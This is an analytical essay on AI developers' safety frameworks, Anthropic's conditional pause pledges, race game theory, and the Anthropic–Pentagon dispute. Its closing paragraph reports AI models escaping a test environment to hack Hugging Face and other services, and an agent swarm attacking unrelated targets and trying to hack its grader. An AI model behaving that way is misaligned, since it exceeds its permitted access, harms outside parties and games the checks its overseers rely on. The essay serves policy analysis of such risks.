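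Mistral defends its approach on principle. It releases its models with open weights, so anyone can download and modify them, and it told Axios that this lets business customers build in whatever controls their work requires. It also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. Both points have some force for ordinary business uses, but they are less reassuring when a user wants no controls at all.

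How much the four companies without frameworks matter depends on the type of harm. Suppose each of the nine developers independently has a 1 percent chance per year of losing control of a dangerous system, and a framework halves that chance. If the five companies with frameworks follow them, the total risk falls from 8.6 to 6.3 percent a year. Nobody has shown that frameworks reduce the risk by half, but the example illustrates how the five can remove much of the accident risk without the other four. The five may account for more than five-ninths of that risk, since the ability to escape human control is likely to appear first in the most advanced models, and the three companies with the highest grades build many of those.

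Deliberate misuse comes much closer to the weakest-link rule. A person who wants help making a pathogen will look for the model with the weakest safeguards. Filters at five companies will not stop that person once a sixth releases an equally capable model without them. Open weights make the problem worse because users can retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards. The developer cannot recall those copies, even if it does business in California or Europe and regulators there fine it.

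When any single actor can cause the harm, the leading companies' frameworks mostly delay it. If their models are the first to reach a dangerous ability, the safeguards keep it from most would-be attackers until a developer without a framework catches up. The length of the delay depends on how far behind other developers are, which no framework controls. The delay is useful if governments use it to put in place defences that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

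## Anthropic's change from an unconditional to a conditional pledge

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy made little allowance for how careful its rivals were. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before 3.0, describes the original promise as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". If the safeguards lagged behind a model's abilities, Anthropic had to pause until they caught up, even if its competitors continued. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, makes most of the company's promises to pause depend on what its competitors do.

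Anthropic's 2023 pledge was unconditional in what it required, but Anthropic could rewrite it at any time. The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists several such changes. At first, a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help would automatically have needed stricter safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that this ability would only prompt further tests and faster preparation. In May 2025, the month it first applied its ASL-3 safeguards, it stopped requiring them to keep out sophisticated insiders, reasoning that few employees could steal a model. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new version on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones.

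### What version 3.0 requires

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for models that could automate AI research. For these models, it recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that even attackers backed by the most capable states could not use stolen model weights to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep records of all critical development work and publish what it finds. The company says it cannot guarantee the safety of AI this advanced on its own.

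The new version also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap and the Risk Report. In the Roadmap, Anthropic sets public goals that it will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. In the Risk Report, due every three to six months, it assesses the dangers of its models and explains why the benefits justify those dangers. Anthropic may argue in these reports that its models add little to the danger other developers already create. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, must both approve the report.

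That extra check is useful because if several developers are all very dangerous, each adds little to the total risk. All of them could then truthfully report a small contribution and carry on.

### The argument for the change

Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem". Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The total risk of an AI catastrophe depends on what all developers do.
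2. If one developer pauses while others go ahead with weak safeguards, the least protected developers set the pace.
3. The developer that pauses loses its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public.
4. A lone pause could therefore leave the world less safe, so Anthropic should not promise one unconditionally.

Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

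Total risk depends on every developer, but one developer's restraint still removes some risk unless the others are almost certain to cause a catastrophe anyway. Anthropic's case for a conditional pledge therefore depends on how its rivals would respond if it paused and on what it would lose.

### How rivals might respond to a pause

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that developers willing to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this risk, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

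Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and each thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. The most capable team then wins, and it chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up. If it leads by 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80 percent.

The model doesn't include pledges, but one is easy to add. If there are two teams and the leader promises full safety, the runner-up can overtake it by cutting its own safety by slightly more than the gap between them.

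| Leader's advantage in capability | Risk of disaster without a pledge | Risk if the leader promises full safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | about 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | about 50% |
| 0.8 | 20% | about 80% |
| More than 1 | 0% | 0% |

The pledge helps a great deal in a close race, because the runner-up no longer has to cut many corners to win. It does harm when the leader is well ahead but can still be caught, because the leader would have been fairly safe without it and the runner-up can win only by being reckless. A less hostile runner-up might prefer to let the careful leader win.

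A third team can reverse the result for close races. Suppose A leads B by 0.2, and B leads C by 0.05. Without a pledge, A wins and the risk is 80 percent. If A promises full safety, B races C and wins with a safety level of 0.05, and the risk rises to 95 percent. Anthropic's fear is therefore more plausible in an industry with several close competitors, as AI now has, than in a race between two.

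Real people may not behave like the teams in the model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who raced in pairs. In each round a player could develop safely and advance one step, or unsafely and advance one and a half. Unsafe choices gave a larger immediate payoff but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. Players whose opponent had just chosen the unsafe option had nearly twice the odds of choosing it themselves. Those who fell behind also tended to take more risks, though the evidence was weaker.

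If, as the experiment suggests, players take more care when their opponent is careful, a visible pause by Anthropic might lead rivals to show some restraint. But the experiment also suggests that a developer that pauses and falls behind may be tempted to skimp on safety later. Both findings are tentative because the researchers turned to these patterns after the data failed to support their main hypotheses. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone.

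### What the developer that pauses would lose

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives the most pessimistic answer. In its model, two developers decide when to deploy an extremely powerful system. The first to deploy pays an investment cost, I, and gains a prize, V, if the system is safe, which has probability π. If the system is unsafe, both developers suffer damage D. When the winner takes the whole prize, the payoffs are:

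- first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- the other developer: −(1 − π)D

The expected damage is the same in both lines and cancels out when a developer compares them, so deploying first is better than coming second whenever πV is greater than I, however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose the investment is 10, the damage 200, and the chance that the system is safe 80 percent. A developer who fears coming second will deploy once the prize exceeds 12.5, even though its own expected losses mean it should wait until the prize exceeds 62.5. The paper calls the range between them the "suicide region". Greater damage widens this region. If the damage doubles, the upper figure rises to 112.5 and the lower one stays the same.

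This result depends on the assumption that if one developer waits, the other will immediately deploy an equally dangerous system, so waiting prevents no damage. If the rival would also wait, or would use the time to make its system safer, waiting would prevent some of the damage. The model is therefore better evidence of what would follow if Anthropic's fear were justified than of whether it is justified.

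The same paper describes how a developer's good intentions can speed up the race. Suppose a developer believes that its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. If an unsafe system causes damage of 200, beating the rival reduces the developer's expected loss by 20, twice the investment, so it would deploy first even if the system earned nothing. The paper calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium" and finds similar reasoning in the public statements of the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, although at most one of their companies can be the safest.

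Pausing may also set back safety research less than Anthropic suggests. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability, and encourages developers to put human and AI labour into making models more powerful instead. A developer that paused would have no newer models to study but more time to study its existing ones. The value of that extra time depends on whether the important dangers appear only in the newest models.

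*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that responsible companies can raise other companies' standards by attracting staff and customers. Amodei thinks this works best for the leading company but admits that it still works to some extent for others, so on his account a company that fell behind would lose only some of its influence. He also admits that being ahead accelerates the whole field.

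A short delay need not ruin a company commercially. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent in November 2026 after Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. One morning's share price is weak evidence, and investors might react very differently to a delay of a year.

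### Appendix A, line by line

The conditional promises are in a short appendix to the policy.

| What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it then promises | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and no competitor will have one soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
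| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has caught up |
| One competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic's promise to be careful when it leads is close to what even a selfish leader would do in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a larger lead lets a team take more precautions. Writing the promise down still helps, because employees can point to it when colleagues want to hurry. But it lapses when the lead disappears, which is when the danger is greatest in the model. It also applies only if there is "clear evidence" that no competitor is close, which will be hard to get if competitors keep their strongest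 models secret.

The promise to match careful competitors lapses if even one developer with a comparable model is careless. The wording also leaves it unclear whether Anthropic would match the least careful of these competitors, the average or the best. The promise to copy a better safeguard applies if even one competitor has one, but not if the safeguard would cost Anthropic more than it cost the competitor.

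Both promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, and Anthropic has changed the definition of that term repeatedly. In February 2026 it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July the threshold was crossed if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research had plausibly helped to double the pace of progress. Anthropic also decided that the threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other obstacles keep overall progress steady. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Outsiders will therefore find it hard to tell when the promises take effect.

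The appendix doesn't cover the situation that originally worried Anthropic. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are within a few months of each other, all have models that can automate AI research, and one competitor has poor security. Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay would apply, because it has no significant lead and not every competitor is careful. Anthropic would still have its unconditional plans, such as keeping safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 and publishing Risk Reports. It might also have to copy an easy-to-adopt safeguard from the more careful competitor, but it would be free to continue.

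In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in other situations. It now says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the appendix does not require a pause. This permits the company to stop but does not oblige it to. The November delay shows that the permission matters somewhat in practice, since Amodei described the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as the latest edition.

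### Matching the weakest competitor

Appendix A resembles a strategy in the minimum-effort game, where a player who can see the others' choices does best by matching the lowest.

In *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026) study players who can bind themselves to rules of this kind. Each player submits a rule that specifies its response to every combination of the others' choices, and an outcome is possible only if it fits all the rules. If everyone's rule is to match the lowest of the others, no player can gain by switching to a different rule. Matching is also safe for a player who doesn't know which common rule the others use, because it does at least as well as adopting that rule.

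The difficulty is that more than one outcome can fit the rules. Suppose companies A and B each promise to use strong safeguards if and only if the other does. The table uses the payoffs from Gudmundsson and Hougaard's version of the stag hunt.

| A's safeguards | B's safeguards | Payoffs to A and B | Do the promises fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 3 and 3 | Yes |
| Strong | Weak | 0 and 2 | No: B has broken its promise |
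| Weak | Strong | 2 and 0 | No: A has broken its promise |
| Weak | Weak | 2 and 2 | Yes |

If both companies start with weak safeguards, each can wait for the other without breaking its pledge. Gudmundsson and Hougaard avoid this problem by assuming that players expect the best of the possible outcomes. They also imagine a computer program that holds the players' deposits, finds an outcome that fits all the rules and carries it out. AI companies have no such program. Anthropic can also change its rule at any time if it publishes the new version by the day it takes effect.

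Matching becomes more fragile with three companies. Suppose their efforts start at 7, 5 and 2, and each then moves to the lower of the other two. The efforts become 2, 2 and 5, and after one more adjustment all three are at 2. With two companies, an unconditional minimum, like Anthropic's promise to keep up its ASL-3 safeguards, can prevent a decline like this. If one company never goes below 4, the other will match it at 4 or higher. With three companies, even if one never goes below 4, the other two can stay at 2 by matching each other.

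### What evidence would decide the outcome

In the two-company example, strong safeguards are A's better choice only if it is more than two-thirds confident that B will have them too. Suppose A starts at 50 percent, and B then announces that its safeguards are strong. If 95 percent of companies with strong safeguards would say so, but 80 percent of companies with weak ones would too, A's confidence rises only to 54 percent. If B instead passes an independent audit that 90 percent of companies with strong safeguards would pass but only 20 percent of those with weak ones would, A's confidence rises from 50 to 82 percent, which is above the two-thirds threshold.

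The most useful evidence would therefore be hard for a careless company to produce. Outsiders could test B's unreleased models and inspect how it protects their weights. A record of B holding back a profitable model until its safeguards were ready would also be persuasive. Anthropic admits that it will often not know enough to tell which of the appendix's situations it is in. Developers who are all trying to be responsible may also disagree about what counts as a strong argument for safety.

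Auditing present safeguards does not help two companies that both have weak ones, because each will correctly learn that the other is not ready. Each needs evidence of what the other will do. They could agree on a date when both will strengthen their safeguards, with auditors checking the preparations, or sign an agreement that takes effect only once enough companies have joined, as the Montreal Protocol did with countries. Or one company could strengthen its safeguards first for a fixed period, and return to its old ones if the other did not follow.

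However, information about how close rivals are to a dangerous model can do harm, because a team that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams took fewer risks when none of them knew any team's capabilities, including their own. In one case, two extremely hostile teams have capabilities that vary over a range twice as wide as the advantage from dropping all precautions. The risk of disaster is then zero if nobody knows any capabilities, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if everyone knows everything.

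*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that reliable monitoring allows a leader to slow down while its rival is far behind, but may provoke the rival to sprint when it sees that the leader is about to finish. The paper suggests sharing the winner's gains so that coming second is less disastrous. Anthropic's promise to be careful when it leads requires this sort of information about capabilities, while its promise to match careful competitors also requires information about safeguards. Auditors might be able to publish information about safeguards without revealing much about capabilities.

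### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's conditions

OpenAI added a condition to its policy before Anthropic did. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It also had to judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

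Google DeepMind's framework, revised in February 2025, contains a vaguer condition. The company describes its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because some of them do much less good unless other developers adopt them too. It warns that its own adoption may depend on whether others provide similar protection, but doesn't say who would decide this or what they would need to know.

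OpenAI's clause holds it to a high standard until a rival does something careless, whereas Anthropic's appendix commits it to match its competitors only once they have all shown that they are careful. Two companies that knew little about each other would both keep their safeguards under OpenAI's clause, but neither would have to delay under Anthropic's. OpenAI's clause is therefore safer when evidence is scarce, though OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions for lowering its standard are met.

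A single careless company could loosen the promises in all three policies, even if its own model never caused any harm. If a fourth developer releases a highly capable model with hardly any safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements, Google DeepMind has grounds for not adopting its own recommendations, and Anthropic no longer has to match its more careful competitors.

### The critics and the defenders

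The most common complaint is that Anthropic broke its word to people who had relied on it. In the defence on the Effective Altruism Forum, the author expected some readers to be upset at the loss of "hard commitments", but thought it had been too easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself irrevocably, given that it could always revise the policy. That describes the policy's terms fairly, but in its own 2025 summary Anthropic called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, so it is hard to blame readers for taking it as one.

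Critics can also object that Anthropic withdrew the pledge before anything had tested it. By the company's own account, it had not yet faced a situation where its safeguards were unready and pausing would have meant falling behind a rival. We learn most about a company's commitment when its pledge becomes hard to keep, and nobody will now find out what Anthropic would have done. The withdrawal also makes its new promises less believable. A competitor deciding whether to rely on Appendix A has to consider that Anthropic may rewrite it too when it becomes inconvenient.

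*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, defends the change on balance, arguing that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. If Anthropic would have abandoned the pause anyway, it did less damage by saying so early than it would have done by letting governments plan around a promise that would fail in an emergency. This defence depends on the prediction that Anthropic would have abandoned the pause, and it would also excuse any company that gave up a difficult promise early enough.

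GovAI also thinks the Risk Reports and Roadmaps make Anthropic more transparent, though both still rely largely on the company's own reporting. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers highly capable models and leaves out important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it. A separate annual review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

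GovAI mainly worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic can answer that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made theirs conditional a year earlier, so it was following them. But Anthropic's example had helped persuade governments that companies could make firm promises, and its retreat may help persuade them that companies can't.

A narrower change would have met many of these objections. Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause, added an exception for cases where a close competitor was going ahead with weak safeguards, and required itself to publish the evidence before using the exception. It would then have had to justify each decision not to pause, whereas under the present policy it needs a reason to pause when it is in a close race with a careless competitor.

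## Military work refused by one AI company and taken by another

A single careless rival could lead Anthropic to loosen its conditional promises. A rival can also undo a company's refusal to sell, because a customer needs only one capable supplier that agrees. The American military has twice had an AI supplier object to its plans, and both times it found other suppliers.

### Google and Project Maven

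The US Department of Defense started Project Maven in 2017 so that software could pick out people, vehicles and buildings in drone video, which was piling up faster than analysts could watch it. After the press reported in March 2018 that Google was one of the suppliers, several thousand employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019.

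Six days later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles. Google promised, unilaterally and without conditions, not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

The Pentagon replaced Google without much trouble, partly because Google finished its contract before leaving. Palantir, a company that builds data systems for armies and intelligence agencies, took over a leading role in 2019, and Amazon and Microsoft also won Maven work. In 2024 Palantir got a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps officers choose targets. The Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion a year later. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes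 the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that the system had replaced "six, eight, ten" others by September 2026.

Google's Maven contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million at first, though some managers had expected it to grow much larger. In October 2018 the company also dropped out of bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles.

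Google's largest competitors did not make the same promise. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that same month that Microsoft would keep selling its technology to the military, and Amazon's Jeff Bezos said the country would be in trouble if big technology companies refused to work with the Pentagon. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020. The protest at Google may have encouraged this, but the principles do not rule out AI weapons.

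On 4 February 2025 Google deleted its list of things it would not build. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They said companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

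This argument goes further than the excuse that someone else will do the work anyway, because it implies that a refusal could help a hostile country get ahead. But other American companies had taken over the Maven work, so Google's refusal could have helped China only if Google would have done the work much better than those companies did.

### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

Anthropic did military work, but its terms for the military had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), says the department already used Anthropic's Claude models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things. PPC Land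 reports that Amodei told CBS that Anthropic supported about 98 to 99 percent of potential uses.

According to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

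Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that today's models were too unreliable to control them. He offered to help make the models more reliable, and said the Pentagon had not accepted. Anthropic objected to surveillance on principle. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

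Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them, implying that another company would do the work if Anthropic refused. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since Hegseth was treating the company as a danger while treating its product as essential.

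The Pentagon said it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or take humans out of targeting decisions. It also offered new wording, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the accompanying legal language would let the military disregard the safeguards "at will". Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The next afternoon President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that it would sue, and that the government had never before publicly applied this label to an American firm.

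### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) names three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two look like the demands that had just ended Anthropic's deal, as Tech Policy Press noted with some puzzlement, but the companies' contracts differ more than their stated limits do.

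| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | All lawful uses except two | "All lawful purposes", with wording on particular uses |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | No independent direction of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data (added 2 March) |
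| High-stakes decisions | No separate limit | None that law or Pentagon policy reserves for a human |
| Enforcement | By contract only | Also by OpenAI's own filters and security-cleared staff, with all use through the cloud |

The weapons clause is the weaker of the two on paper, because it forbids only what other rules already forbid. The main Pentagon directive requires testing and human judgement but doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. But the published sentence about human control doesn't give a date for the rules it refers to.

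OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only contract excludes. This restriction makes such a weapon harder to build, but a model in a data centre could presumably control a drone over a reliable data link.

The surveillance clause at first banned "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim to have prevented mass surveillance "misleading at best", and The Intercept (2026) complained that the company offered no proof. On 2 March OpenAI announced a stronger clause that explicitly covers personal data bought from commercial sellers, the loophole Amodei had described four days earlier. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services. The new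 clause still bans only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, so it may not cover information about Americans that the military collects while looking for something else.

OpenAI has the stronger argument on enforcement. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and had no technical means to stop a forbidden use. OpenAI says it can check for itself that nobody crosses its red lines, because it runs the filters and can update them. It is uncertain how long OpenAI can keep doing so. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a June 2026 presidential memo barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves. If officials decide that a stricter filter degrades a model, OpenAI will need permission to install one.

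### What the courts changed

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts, and they disagreed.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, but by then it was undisputed that Anthropic could not reach a model once the military had installed it. OpenAI's filters and cloud service give it more control over its models than Anthropic ever had. Lin also noted that on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation letter, Under Secretary Emil Michael had emailed Amodei a draft contract and written, "I think we are very close here."

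Judge Lin struck down one designation. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). But she did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and nobody disputed that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was about sabotage by hostile states and did not fit a contractor that openly enforced its own terms. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department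 of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

Negotiations did not restore the contract either, although the government remained interested in Anthropic's technology. In April senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and the press reported that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had started using it.

### How much of the work moved

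Michael said in September that about 90 percent of the classified work Claude had been doing for the military had moved to other suppliers, including everything on Maven. He claimed that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok "way faster than both of them" (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports both remarks). Michael was defending his own decision, but the move itself is not in doubt. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) had described tests of OpenAI, Google and xAI models in June. Smaller firms also benefited. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) found that defence start-ups were suddenly getting calls from generals and investors.

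The Pentagon meant to remove Claude by the end of August but stopped using it only around the beginning of October, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean article based on BBC reporting. Claude stayed in service during those seven months while its replacements arrived, so military use of AI did not pause. Anthropic offered to supply Claude at nominal cost during the transition so that troops would not lose important tools in the middle of a war (Amodei, 2026, *Where things stand with the Department of War*).

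All this was ordinary work that Anthropic had wanted to keep. Nobody outside the government knows whether it has used another company's model for the two purposes Anthropic refused. The Pentagon denied wanting either, and would probably keep them secret if it changed its mind.

The displacement formula depends on how much of the work moves to a new supplier and how dangerously that supplier does it. Nearly all of the ordinary work moved. It is unknown how much of the refused work did, or how much danger Claude would have added by doing it without limits. If the Pentagon really had no plans for the refused uses, that danger was small, at least for now, and the choice between refusing and agreeing made little difference.

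The danger of the replacements is also uncertain. OpenAI's filters might make its models safer than an unrestricted Claude, while a supplier with no limits might be more dangerous. Suppose Anthropic refused a dangerous use and all of it moved elsewhere, half to a supplier half as dangerous as Claude would have been and half to one twice as dangerous. The total danger would be a quarter higher than if Anthropic had done the work. If all of it moved to the first supplier, the total would be half as high as with Claude.

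With Maven in 2018, too, nearly all the work Google gave up went to other companies, and it is hard to judge how dangerous their work was compared with Google's. Google said its software was for non-offensive purposes, whereas the later system helps choose targets. But that system came years afterwards, and Google's version might have developed in the same direction.

### Whether the refusals were futile

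There is a fairly strong case that refusing is futile. Both times the military got what it wanted from other companies, and by 2026 it had learned to keep several suppliers. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of Anthropic. A company that objects now has less bargaining power than Anthropic did, because another company's model may already be running on the same network.

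Refusing also cost Anthropic much more than it had cost Google. Anthropic lost an agreement worth up to $200 million, and says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. In April, the appeals court declined to suspend the designation and described this as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Other suppliers may not see the risk as contained. Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and such an example discourages other companies from refusing.

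Even so, Anthropic's refusal had effects that Google's did not. OpenAI took the contract but felt obliged to explain publicly why it was not giving up the same limits. Within days, it strengthened its surveillance clause on the point Amodei had raised. It may have wanted these limits anyway, and press criticism probably hurried it along. But the critics mostly compared its terms with Anthropic's, which they could not have done if Anthropic had quietly signed. OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, and said Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk.

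Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. If their employers had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or settle for weaker models. But at least three companies would have had to trust one another during a week of threats, and competitors who agree to refuse a customer may also break antitrust law.

At most, the public record supports the claim that Anthropic's refusal improved the written terms of one rival's contract. It is much harder to show that the refusal changed anything the military did.

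### The argument that law should set the limits

The government's central argument was that it, rather than its suppliers, should make military decisions. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said it would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", in a statement quoted by Common Dreams. On this view, elected leaders answer to voters and courts for how they use force, while a company's executives answer to neither. A supplier that can forbid a lawful use has a veto over national defence, and different suppliers might forbid different things.

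Michael also raised a practical objection. He said Anthropic had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits, which would work badly in the middle of an attack. Anthropic denied wanting any part in operational decisions and said its two limits had never affected a government mission.

The government's argument is stronger than its critics usually acknowledge, because another company can take the work that one refuses. A law against mass surveillance with AI would bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it used, so the Pentagon couldn't avoid the law by switching suppliers. Anyone who thinks these uses are dangerous should prefer a law to one company's terms of service.

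But the argument works only if the law already deals with the danger, and Anthropic complained that it doesn't. Buying Americans' location data in bulk is largely legal, and the rules on autonomous weapons are mostly the Pentagon's own. Allowing "all lawful uses" therefore leaves many of the limits up to the customer. Congress could change this, and Anthropic's two limits have some support there. The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026) calls both "commonsense policies".

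The argument also doesn't justify punishing a company that declines. A government can insist that suppliers accept its terms and buy from those that do, and Amodei agreed that this was the Pentagon's right. But the designation and the order to contractors went well beyond changing suppliers.

The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European developer that objected to a military use would also have to rely on its contract, as Constantin points out.

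## The 2026 pledges on outside evaluators and slower development

AI developers test their most powerful models in private and mostly report on themselves, so outsiders can see little of that testing, much as Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access like that of its own employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise that day. Both companies had also begun to talk about slowing AI development.

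An accident in July had made such promises more urgent. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

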